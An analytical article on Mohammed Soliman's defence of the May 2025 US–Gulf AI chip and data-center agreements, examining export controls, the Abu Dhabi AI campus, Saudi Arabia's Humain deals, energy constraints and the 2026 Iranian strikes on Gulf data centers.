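# Mohammed Soliman on the May 2025 US–Gulf AI and data-center agreements

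## Who Soliman is and what was announced in May 2025

The US government, American technology companies, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced the US–Gulf AI agreements during President Donald Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. The agreements cover advanced AI chips, most of which American firms design, and the very large data centers that house them. Since 2023 Washington had limited the supply of these chips to the Gulf, mainly because it feared that China would obtain them or gain the use of them. Under the agreements, Saudi Arabia and the UAE would buy the chips in large numbers, build data centers for them and invest in data centers in the United States.

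Mohammed Soliman is a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington. He has defended the agreements since the week after the visit, first in interviews and then in a series of papers. He thinks the agreements tie a rich and ambitious region to American technology before China can supply an alternative, and that they change what the United States and the Gulf states want from each other.

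### Soliman's work and disclosed interests

Soliman trained as an engineer at the Egyptian Aviation Academy and worked in Cairo as an engineer and consultant. He later earned a master's degree in foreign service at Georgetown University, according to his Middle East Institute staff page, *Mohammed Soliman*. In his book *West Asia: A New American Grand Strategy in the Middle East*, published in January 2026, he urges the United States to give up nation-building in the region and help build a regional order that links Europe to the Indo-Pacific. The AI agreements fit that programme well because they bind the Gulf to the United States through commerce and technology without committing troops.

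He is also a director at McLarty Associates, an advisory firm, where he advises investors and companies on technology, AI, finance and energy, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute's biography, *Mohammed Soliman*. His Middle East Institute page lists no clients. In his longest paper on the subject, *From Crude to Compute* (2025), Soliman thanks the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of the venture-capital firm General Catalyst, for supporting the work. Teresa Carlson, that institute's founding president, sat on the launch panel with him, according to the Middle East Institute. The paper includes a statement that its opinions are Soliman's alone.

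The Middle East Institute's *2024 Contributors* (2025) lists gifts from all six Gulf monarchies. The UAE embassy gave $1,775,000, the largest gift of the year, and Qatar's gave $770,000. The Saudi embassy gave $50,000, Kuwait's gave $35,000, and Bahrain's and Oman's gave $10,000 each. Among companies, Aramco Americas, an arm of the Saudi state oil company, gave $200,000. G42, the Abu Dhabi technology company that leads the UAE's AI effort, gave $25,000, as did the Saudi mining company Ma'aden. *2025 Contributors* (2025), which covers the first nine months of that year, lists $1,312,500 from the UAE embassy and $1,000,000 from Qatar's, with no entry for G42, Aramco or the Saudi embassy. Gulf governments account for about 40 percent of the listed money in each period. Neither list includes Nvidia, OpenAI or the other large American companies in the agreements. The lists also don't give the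 purpose of any gift, so they don't show whether any of the money paid for Soliman's research.

### Compute, AI chips and export licences

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers using huge quantities of data, and inference is running the trained model to answer requests. Both require enormous numbers of simple calculations that can be done at the same time, and AI chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs), are built for that. A developer of a leading model links many thousands of these chips in one data center. The chips use so much electricity that the industry measures such sites by power. One gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and Soliman equates it with roughly 500,000 advanced chips.

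Soliman argues in the December report that compute differs from roads or electricity because every modern state has those, while few can bring together the newest chips and the power, money and engineers to use them. A government can therefore try to slow a rival's progress in AI by limiting its access to compute. The United States began doing so in October 2022, when it restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to China, citing their value for weapons design, intelligence and military planning.

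The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls chip exports through licences. A company must apply for one before sending a chip above a set performance threshold to a listed country. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions on who may use the chips and how. The requirement covers Nvidia's chips even though a Taiwanese company manufactures them, because their design and the tools that make them are American. In October 2023 BIS extended the requirement to more than 40 other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Officials worried about diversion, in which a buyer passes chips on to someone barred from having them, and about remote access, in which a Chinese customer rents them over the internet.

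### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, BIS issued a far broader set of rules, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy chips with few limits. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, could in practice buy none. Nearly all other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia as well as India, Israel and Poland, could buy chips only up to a cap.

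For a country in the middle group, the basic ceiling was about 50,000 Nvidia H100-class chips in total for 2025 through 2027. However, a company based in such a country could apply for a special status and, if it met strict security conditions, build up to about 320,000 chips' worth of capacity by the end of 2027. American cloud companies could get a separate status that required them to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and place no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country. The rule would therefore have allowed Microsoft or Amazon to build in the Gulf, but it would have prevented any Gulf state from becoming one of the main locations of American compute.

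The Trump administration never applied the rule. Most of its requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the day Trump landed in Riyadh, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and write a replacement, and told its staff not to enforce the old one in the meantime. Officials complained that the rule overloaded companies with paperwork and insulted dozens of friendly governments by placing them in a second tier. Soliman describes the change as a move from containment to "strategic diffusion", meaning that Washington would try to spread American AI technology abroad so that other countries build on it.

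Dropping the Diffusion Rule removed the ceiling but left the 2023 licence requirement in place. Gulf buyers still needed BIS's permission for each purchase, and BIS didn't approve the first large sales to the UAE until October. Accounts of the visit that treat the end of the rule as the opening of the market omit this requirement.

### The visit, 12 to 16 May 2025

The main AI announcements, in order:

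- 12 May: Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched Humain, a state-owned AI company.
- 13 May, Riyadh: Nvidia agreed to supply Humain with chips for data centers of up to 500 megawatts.
- 13 May: AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, announced a chip and infrastructure partnership with Humain.
- 13 May: Qualcomm and Humain agreed to develop data centers and a chip-design center together.
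- 13 May: Amazon Web Services and Humain announced an "AI Zone" in the kingdom worth more than $5 billion.
- 13 May: the Saudi company DataVolt pledged $20 billion for data centers in the United States.
- 14 May: Trump met the Gulf leaders in Riyadh and flew on to Qatar, where aircraft and defence orders dominated.
- 15 May, Abu Dhabi: Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled a 5-gigawatt UAE–US AI Campus, which G42 will build.
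- 15 May: the two governments announced an AI partnership meant to open a route for Emirati purchases of advanced American chips.
- 16 May: Trump left Abu Dhabi.

Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt project on the campus involving OpenAI, was announced a week later, on 22 May, though writers often describe it as part of the visit.

The White House valued the deals with the UAE at more than $200 billion across all industries. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the two countries also announced Emirati plans to buy 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025 to 2027. Each year's purchase would be ten times the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year ceiling, and the chips would be newer and faster. The plans did not guarantee delivery. In Abu Dhabi, Trump said the countries had agreed to "create a path" for the purchases, Amy Gunia reported for CNN in *Will 'massive' Gulf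 deals cement the US lead in the race*. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a critic of large chip sales to the region, told her he was still waiting for the full details. Soliman gave his best-known verdict in the same article, while much of this was unsettled.

### "No longer about crude"

"It's no longer about crude; it's mostly about compute," Soliman told Gunia of the US–Gulf relationship. Under the old bargain, known as oil for security, the Gulf states kept oil flowing to world markets and the United States protected them. Soliman had been urging a replacement before there were any deals. In *Realigning US-Saudi relations for the AI era*, published on 5 May, Soliman (2025) called for a partnership with Saudi Arabia built on AI and digital infrastructure. The visit gave him evidence for a view he already held, and it is fair to read his early comments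 with that in mind.

His fullest immediate response was a podcast that he recorded on 19 May, three days after Trump left, and that the Middle East Institute released on 22 May. According to the summary of the podcast, *AI, Tech, and the Future of US-Gulf Relations* (2025), he described a shift from oil and arms to compute and data infrastructure, and discussed the energy shortage behind AI, US export controls and the Gulf's wish to serve emerging markets. Soliman (2025) applied the idea to Humain in a 5 June article, *Saudi Arabia's AI ambition, and what it means for the United States*. He was more careful there than on CNN, writing that Saudi alignment with Washington "is not guaranteed" and would depend on American export policy and on continued investment in both directions.

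Soliman said in the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'* that the agreements "are more about China than about the Gulf", because they bring the region into the American AI stack. An AI stack is the set of layers an AI system depends on, from energy, chips and data centers to cloud services, models and applications. He worries that China sells a weaker stack for less money and that many countries will find it good enough. In the December report, he says China cannot yet make and export advanced chips in the numbers that gigawatt sites require, but may close the gap within a few years, so the United States has limited time to "lock the Gulf into its AI ecosystem".

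Soliman also sets out the exchange in full in the December report. The United States has chips and engineers but is short of electricity. The Gulf has gas, oil, sunshine, land and sovereign wealth funds that can commit billions quickly, but it lacks chips and trained people. Soliman projects that the six Gulf monarchies could take 5 to 10 percent of the world's new AI chips over the following decade if the United States approves the exports. He cites no source for that range.

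Winter-Levy and his Carnegie colleague Alasdair Phillips-Robins had argued in *Foreign Policy* on 8 May, just before the visit, that the United States should not offshore its AI to the Middle East. Soliman takes their alternative to be building with allies such as Canada, Norway and Australia. He answers that demand is growing too fast for Washington to choose, and that it should build at home, with allies and in the Gulf at the same time. That works if energy is the main constraint on AI, but if chips are scarcer than power, a chip that goes to Abu Dhabi is one that Norway or Texas does not get. Soliman concedes that chips limit growth worldwide. He proposes more factories for the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, perhaps including one in the Gulf, but these would take years to build and could not have made more chips available in 2025 or 2026.

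Two months later, in a primer for general readers, he concluded firmly that energy was the true constraint. Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, cites an estimate that data centers' share of US electricity use would rise from 4.4 percent to 12 percent by 2028. Twelve percent is the top of the range estimated by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and the bottom is 6.7 percent. Either figure would put real strain on the American power supply, but the case for building abroad is much stronger at the higher one.

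Soliman also wrote a policy memo on the chip exports to Humain and G42 that the Commerce Department authorised on 19 November 2025. He described them as part of a wider American "Compute Diplomacy" that the May visit had consolidated, according to the Middle East Institute.

Soliman had softened the slogan by the February primer. He writes there that oil for security "is being joined by something new", and he expects the two to overlap for a long time, with the United States still having reason to care about Gulf oil installations. He calls the new element "compute-for-alignment", in which Gulf states adopt American technology but the United States takes on no duty to defend them. He reasons that operators can copy data and shift work away from a damaged data center, whereas nobody can move an oil field. This is hard to reconcile with the first half of the paper, where he argues that compute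 gives states power because it is scarce and hard to assemble. A Gulf data center that Americans could easily do without would need no American protection, but it would also give Abu Dhabi and Riyadh much less of the influence that Soliman expects compute to bring them.

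## The Abu Dhabi campus and Stargate UAE

The biggest AI project to come out of Trump's visit is a planned 5-gigawatt data-center site in Abu Dhabi. Gunia reported that Goldman Sachs at the time put the capacity of all the world's data centers at about 59 gigawatts, so the site would equal more than 8 percent of the total. The site, the first project on it and the agreement between the two governments are separate, though many accounts treat them as a single deal called Stargate. Only the first project has named corporate partners, a reported price and a starting date.

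### The partnership, the campus and the first project

The US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership commits the two governments to cooperate on AI and to control who gets access to American technology. According to MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*, the US State Department said a joint working group to carry out the agreement and check progress would start within 30 days.

Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt commercial project on the 10-square-mile UAE–US AI Campus. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and the companies plan to switch on the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The project is named after Stargate, the joint venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank build data centers in the United States.

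Soliman conflates the Abu Dhabi campus with Stargate UAE in his December report. He describes Stargate UAE in one passage as a plan for a 5-gigawatt campus and in another, correctly, as part of a larger site that will reach 5 gigawatts. The UAE embassy in Washington was also inconsistent. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the ambassador calls Stargate UAE the "first mover" under the partnership. Another version of the statement, published by the embassy with the same date, gives that role to the 5-gigawatt campus and lists the same six companies as partners. Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* describes a "$500 billion Stargate project" in the UAE, but that figure is for the American venture. Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion.

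The mix-up makes the companies' commitment look five times as large as it is. The six partners have signed up for 1 gigawatt. The official announcement in May 2025 listed no tenants, price or dates for the other 4 gigawatts.

### What the governments announced and what the press reported

Two American statements of 15 May 2025 set out the official terms. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 will build the campus and operate it with several American companies. Only American hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google) and approved cloud providers may use the compute. The department expects the site to run on nuclear, solar and gas power and to serve customers within 2,000 miles, where nearly half the world's population lives.

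The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) describes the matching investment. The UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" U.S. data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. Completing the Abu Dhabi campus would therefore oblige the UAE to put money into at least 5 gigawatts of American capacity. But the wording is loose enough that the UAE could apparently meet this commitment by lending to a project that an American company already intended to build.

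Neither statement includes a number of chips. Reuters and other outlets had first reported that a pending deal would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a figure the Congressional Research Service later used. MEED pointed out that the White House and State Department had also not said which chips the campus would use.

Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* cites press reports that G42 would receive a fifth of the 500,000 chips each year, or 100,000, and that American companies with data centers on the campus would receive the rest. It was unclear how an American company would qualify for a share, or whether G42 might own the whole site and rent out parts of it. Ownership is sensitive because Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

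### How many chips the campus needs

Soliman's January memo, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), uses a ratio of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, which means the campus would need 2.5 million chips. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation estimated in May 2025 that the campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, as Combs reported in *UAE chip deal*. Both men in effect allow 2 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) offers some support for the ratio. It gives a likely 100,000 Nvidia chips for the 200 megawatts opening in 2026, which also works out to 2 kilowatts per chip.

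| | Power | Chips needed | Years of the full reported quota | Years of G42's share alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | 100,000 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 500,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Whole campus | 5 GW | 2,500,000 | 5 | 25 |

Filling the campus would take five years of imports at the full reported rate. AI chips last three to five years before their owners need to replace them, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*. By the time the last chips arrived, the first would be due for replacement, and the UAE would have to keep importing about 500,000 a year to keep the site full. The exact number will change, because newer chips tend to draw more power and fewer of them fit into a gigawatt, but the UAE will still need a steady supply of American export licences.

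Actual approvals have been far smaller. The November 2025 authorisation covered up to 35,000 chips, which would draw about 70 megawatts. In the memo, Soliman calls the authorisation modest and argues that it matters for the precedent it sets.

### Construction so far

None of the campus appears to have been running by mid-November 2026. Construction of Stargate UAE began in 2025, and in June 2026 TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase would start operating before the end of the year. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still reported that the first 200 megawatts were expected in 2026. A press release of 17 November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), describes them as "supposed to be live this year". The last two sources are thin,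 but they agree with each other and with Reuters. If the companies meet the date, they will have opened a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 percent of the planned campus.

The remaining 4 gigawatts may never be built on one site. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that six people familiar with the plans told Reuters the UAE was revising them after Iranian attacks on the Gulf. Four of the six expected a network of data centers across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were also considering air defences and underground buildings. The first phase would go ahead with some added protection. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the details. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a new plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and timetable.

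Doubts about a single campus predate the war. In 2025, Just Security suggested that companies might see a greater risk of commercial espionage on a shared site, and that Washington might fear a national project that put all the chips in one place. Dispersing the 2.5 million chips would make it harder to train one enormous model on all of them. It would matter much less for inference, which operators can spread over many buildings. The Commerce Department advertised inference for customers across Asia and Africa as the campus's use.

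### Soliman's energy argument

Soliman bases his case for putting so much compute in Abu Dhabi on electricity. He made it in a column for *The Indian Express* on 21 May 2025, five days after Trump left the Gulf. Vision IAS, an Indian exam-preparation service, summarised the column under its original headline, *Energy, not chips, will determine AI supremacy* (2025). According to the summary, he argued that Washington had focused on controlling chips and overlooked the power needed to run them.

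Soliman's argument starts with a shortage of power in the United States, which he told Gunia has "a huge problem" fuelling its data centers. In the December report, he argues that power is a harder limit than some others, such as training data. Developers can pay experts to produce more data, though slowly, but a data center cannot run without electricity.

He then argues that the United States has no immediate domestic solution to the shortage because new energy infrastructure, he told Gunia, takes capital, land and time. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, an American data center takes about two years to build, but a new high-voltage line takes five to ten years to enter service.

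Soliman argues that the Gulf has what the United States lacks. According to the December report, the six Gulf monarchies hold 21.4 percent of the world's natural gas reserves and four of its ten largest sovereign wealth funds. The UAE's Barakah nuclear plant alone can produce over 5.3 gigawatts, slightly more than the campus would draw. Soliman also cites an International Energy Agency projection that the Gulf will add 40 gigawatts of renewable capacity by 2028. That figure overstates the steady power available, since a solar farm's output averages only about a quarter of its rated capacity and a busy data center draws power around the clock. According to Vision IAS's summary of the column, he calls the combination of cheap energy, data infrastructure and capital a "compute triangle" that no other region can match. In the later primer, he concludes that the Gulf is the place best able to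 turn chips into working compute quickly.

By December, however, Soliman was calling chips "a de facto cap on global scaling" and conceding that allocation risks becoming zero-sum. His answer, apart from more factories, is that Europe should have become the regional base for this kind of computing but didn't, so the Gulf took its place. That may explain why Abu Dhabi is ready to receive the chips, but it doesn't make them less scarce. His position is also odd given that he had written seven months earlier that energy would decide the contest.

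The evidence from 2026 supports the column more than the concession. At Davos in January, Elon Musk predicted that the industry would soon produce more chips than it could turn on, except in China, according to Asia Times. The International Energy Agency estimates that grid bottlenecks and connection queues put about 20 percent of planned data-center capacity at risk by 2030, Mint reported. The report carried by LexisNexis says heavy spending has eased the earlier difficulty of obtaining chips. If chips in Virginia are sitting idle for lack of power, the United States loses little by sending some to Abu Dhabi, and most of the zero-sum worry disappears. But Musk was making a forecast, and the agency's estimate implies that about 80 percent of planned capacity is not at risk. Together they suggest that power had become a tighter limit, but they do not show that the United States could not build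 enough at home.

In Abu Dhabi, the supply of chips was a more immediate problem than electricity, because the UAE could not import them without American permission. Soliman's January memo is largely about this problem. He asks the Commerce Department to publish its security requirements and set a timetable for deliveries, so that the chips arrive when the data centers are ready for them.

The first phase also shows little of the Gulf's promised speed. If the 200 megawatts open at the end of 2026, they will have taken about nineteen months from the announcement, compared with an American average of two years. The advantage would have to come in the later gigawatts, where the American grid is slowest, but that part of the campus is now under revision.

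### Whether the UAE has the power

Soliman mostly discusses energy across the Gulf as a whole, but the campus will draw on the UAE's grid. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus at full capacity could use as much electricity as a quarter of the country's current demand. Gas produces 72 percent of the UAE's power. Supplying all 5 gigawatts would take about a billion more cubic feet of gas a day, a tenth of what the state company ADNOC Gas now supplies, according to *Why Trump's Gulf Tour Matters for Energy, AI, and Geopolitics*, from Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy. ADNOC Gas already expected domestic demand to grow by 6 percent a year. The center still thinks the UAE has an advantage over its competitors because it can expand several fuels at once and find sites for power plants quickly.

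Neighbouring countries could supply only a little of the campus's power. The grid that links the six Gulf monarchies can carry at most 1.2 gigawatts, less than a quarter of what the campus would need, and the countries use it mainly for emergencies. Soliman proposes enlarging the grid for AI.

Soliman's primer also gives a forecast of 3.3 gigawatts of data-center capacity by 2030 for all six Gulf countries together, three times the present level. That fits poorly with a rapid build of the Abu Dhabi campus, which alone is supposed to reach 5 gigawatts. If the forecast is right, most of the campus will still be unbuilt at the end of the decade, by which time several of the slow American power lines would be in service. Elsewhere in the primer, he writes that Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar are planning 8 to 10 gigawatts. The gap between the forecast and these plans is a fair measure of how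 much of the Gulf's advantage has yet to be built.

### Moving American AI abroad

On 16 May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accepted that well-designed deals could open markets for American companies and draw the Gulf closer to the United States. But they worried that very large exports could move a growing American industry abroad and give power over a strategic technology to governments whose interests only partly match American ones. Winter-Levy told Gunia that a large concentration of American compute in the region could give Gulf governments leverage over US technology companies and over foreign policy.

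That leverage would arise because a company that runs its services from Abu Dhabi needs Emirati land and power and the continued goodwill of the government. In a serious dispute, according to Just Security, a Gulf state could freeze payments, go back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. Washington could respond by stopping licences, which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider its strongest tool because chips age so fast. But that takes years to work, and a government that controls the building can act in a day.

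How much control the UAE would gain depends on who holds the chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy set out rough thresholds, measured in Nvidia's older H100 chips. More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents for Gulf companies within two years would put those companies on track to build data centers of the largest class. More than a million for a single company by 2027 could be enough for the world's largest training cluster. They estimate that one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips equals about 2.5 H100s. If G42's reported 100,000 chips a year were GB200s, it would receive the equivalent of 500,000 H100s in two years and 750,000 in three, passing the lower threshold but not the higher one. The full quota would pass a million in the first year, so whether G42 stays under the higher threshold depends on the reported split between it and the American companies. Winter-Levy told Gunia that the risks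 would be more limited if American companies controlled and operated the data centers, which is what the Commerce Department said would happen.

A further risk, Just Security warned, is that American companies able to expand in the Gulf will push less for faster permits and more power at home. The remedy Soliman favours would then help prolong the shortage his argument starts from. Washington could guard against this by making cloud companies keep a large share of their chips in the United States, or by releasing later batches only as building at home keeps pace. The UAE's matching investment in the United States could also help. On Soliman's own account, though, American data centers are short of electricity much more than of money, and an Emirati-financed site in Texas has to wait for the grid like any other.

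Soliman responds that the United States should build data centers at home, in allied countries and in the Gulf at the same time, and link those in the Gulf with others in Europe and elsewhere. He considers relying on foreign partners alone an unacceptable risk. He argues that Canada, Norway and Australia will remain allies wherever the data centers are built, but that American influence in the Gulf could shrink badly if the United States holds back and its competitors don't.

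This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants no American AI infrastructure in the Gulf. It is weaker against Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who asked how much to send and on what terms. Soliman offers no rule for dividing scarce chips among the United States, its allies and the Gulf. On leverage, he relies on operators being able to move work between data centers. They can do so only if another data center has room, and a company that went to Abu Dhabi because it could not get enough power in the United States would have trouble finding that room at home.

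## The Saudi Humain agreements and the end of oil for security

Humain announced separate deals with several American suppliers during Trump's visit to Riyadh, and Saudi Arabia has no equivalent of the Abu Dhabi campus with its fixed group of partners. The company had launched the day before Trump landed. Soliman wrote in June 2025 that the timing was deliberate, because Riyadh wanted AI rather than energy and arms at the centre of its relationship with Washington. The Public Investment Fund, with over $900 billion in assets, had already set aside more than $40 billion for AI ventures.

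### What the companies agreed

The companies announced the deals in press releases, which mostly gave maximum figures and intentions. Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* sets out the Nvidia and AMD terms, and Soliman's June article covers the others. DataVolt, a separate Saudi company, made its pledge in the same round of announcements.

| Partner | Terms announced in May 2025 | Kind of commitment |
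|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 18,000 GB300 chips first; up to 500 MW and several hundred thousand chips over five years | A first purchase that needed a US licence, then a plan |
| AMD | Up to $10 billion of AI computing capacity over five years | A partnership with a ceiling |
| Qualcomm | Data centers, a chip-design center, and Humain's Arabic model ALLaM on Qualcomm devices | A memorandum of understanding |
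| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | An "AI Zone" of data centers worth over $5 billion | An investment plan |
| DataVolt | $20 billion for data centers in the United States | A pledge |

AMD's deal had produced the clearest result by late 2026. Systems in Saudi Arabia using its MI355X chips were serving customers by the start of September, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). AMD, Cisco and Humain plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027 through a joint venture, which aims for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030.

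In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced an expansion of up to 84 megawatts, about a sixth of the 500 megawatts in the original plan. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the expansion involves about 27,000 chips, with the first due before the end of the year, and that Humain gave no contract value. Those figures work out to about 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a gigawatt would power roughly 320,000 chips, over a third fewer than Soliman's 500,000. The original 500 megawatts would power about 160,000, which is hard to reconcile with "several hundred thousand".

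In October 2025, Qualcomm and Humain quantified their memorandum, announcing a target of 200 megawatts of Qualcomm's AI chips, starting in 2026. Amazon's AI Zone is separate from an older project, the AWS cloud region in Saudi Arabia, so the region's opening would not show that Amazon and Humain had built the AI Zone. Amazon announced the $5.3 billion region in March 2024 and plans to open it in December 2026, according to ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026).

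DataVolt's pledge was the loosest of the five. The Center on Global Energy Policy warned in May 2025 that such investment pledges were not binding and that companies could change their plans. By September 2026, DataVolt and Humain had started building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the kingdom's Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).

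### Humain's targets

Humain aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of data-center capacity by 2030 and 6.6 gigawatts by 2034. Al Majalla puts the current capacity of all the Gulf's data centers at just over 850 megawatts, less than half of Humain's 2030 target.

The AMD and Nvidia plans would cover at most about 1.5 gigawatts of Humain's 2030 target. The data centers themselves are further behind. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported that in October Humain invited bids for a 100-megawatt data center in Riyadh, worth about $1 billion, with an option to double it. With that option and the first part of Oxagon, Humain would have 300 megawatts, about a sixth of its target. A week later, MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) described the region's planned data centers as almost entirely at the design stage.

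Money is another difficulty. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, estimates that a gigawatt costs $30 billion to $50 billion, so the 2030 target would cost $57 billion to $95 billion. In November Humain signed loans of up to $667 million from the Saudi National Infrastructure Fund. About $293 million will buy chips for some 25 megawatts, and $373 million will pay for grid connections able to serve up to 1 gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Building connections early is sensible if chips will arrive faster than power lines, but Humain must still pay for nearly all the chips. Aramco, the state oil company, owns 49 percent of Humain, according to the same report, so oil is still paying for much of the compute.

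### The Gulf as a "swing region"

In June 2025 Soliman called the Gulf a "swing region" in the AI race, meaning it could side with either the United States or China. He saw the Saudi plan as an attempt to sell compute to African and Asian customers, so the country that supplied Riyadh would also gain a route into those markets. He thought Saudi Arabia's willingness to use American chips and standards was a good sign but did not guarantee alignment with the United States.

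A swing region has influence only if it can plausibly side with the rival power. For the largest data centers, the Gulf can't yet do that because, by Soliman's own account, China cannot export enough advanced chips. The Gulf has more choice over software and networks. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have spent nearly a decade building in the region, and their systems are still in use, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). The Week also points to cheap, capable Chinese models that anyone can download. These models can run on Nvidia chips, so a Saudi data center full of American hardware could sell Chinese AI to customers in Africa. Soliman tends to assume that a country that buys American chips will also adopt the rest of the American stack.

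Later events suggest that Soliman was right to be cautious about Saudi Arabia in particular. He reports that in May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington said his country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that the UAE, Qatar and Israel signed a US-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains on 15 November. It does not name Saudi Arabia among the Middle Eastern signatories. Engelsberg Ideas' *Why the Gulf states won't side with America* predicts that the war with Iran will encourage more hedging across the Gulf.

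Humain's first big customers also differ from those Soliman described. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 of the 84 megawatts in the October expansion are for an unnamed American customer. The first customer for Humain's campus at Neom, the development that includes Oxagon, is Nebius, an Amsterdam-based AI cloud company, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Either company may use the capacity to serve Africa and Asia. But American companies also have a domestic reason to look abroad, since 70 percent of Americans oppose AI data centers in their area, according to a Gallup poll cited in the Arab Gulf States Institute's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026). If American companies are the main source of demand, Saudi Arabia will be relieving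 a shortage in the United States more than opening new markets for American technology. That would be useful to Washington, but it would also be closer to the offshoring that Winter-Levy and Phillips-Robins warned about.

### Compute-for-alignment

Soliman argues in his 2026 primer that Gulf compute will benefit the United States without creating a defence obligation like the one that came with oil. The older bargain still held in May 2025, when Saudi Arabia announced $142 billion of American defence purchases, about seven times DataVolt's pledge, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy.

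Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar are planning 8 to 10 gigawatts of data-center capacity. Soliman writes that they will spread it over many sites, power grids and operators, so an attacker could not end their data-center business by destroying a few buildings. Because operators can also move work elsewhere, he argues, losing a data center would be expensive but would not resemble an oil shock.

Soliman calls compute "hierarchical and scarce" when he explains its value, but "not a scarce, singular asset" when he explains why it is safe. Both can be true up to a point, since few countries can assemble a large cluster of advanced chips, but no single cluster is irreplaceable.

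However, chips are much harder to replace than data. A bank with good backups can restart its services in another country within hours or days. To replace a destroyed 1-gigawatt site, operators would need about 500,000 spare chips somewhere else, by Soliman's ratio, and owners of scarce chips rarely leave them idle. The world could absorb such a loss while the Gulf has little of its compute, but this would be much harder if the Gulf reached the 5 to 10 percent share of new chips that Soliman projects. Similarly, oil importers worried about the Gulf even though one barrel can replace another, because the region held most of the world's spare production capacity.

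### The attacks of March 2026

The war with Iran tested the argument almost immediately. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the UAE, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

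Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that, according to Iran's Fars News Agency, the Bahrain attack was meant to identify the role of such centers in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its work on AWS. Iran later threatened the regional infrastructure of 17 American companies and G42, according to Foreign Policy. Another strike reportedly hit Amazon's Bahrain site a day after the Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies, according to Verdict's *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*.

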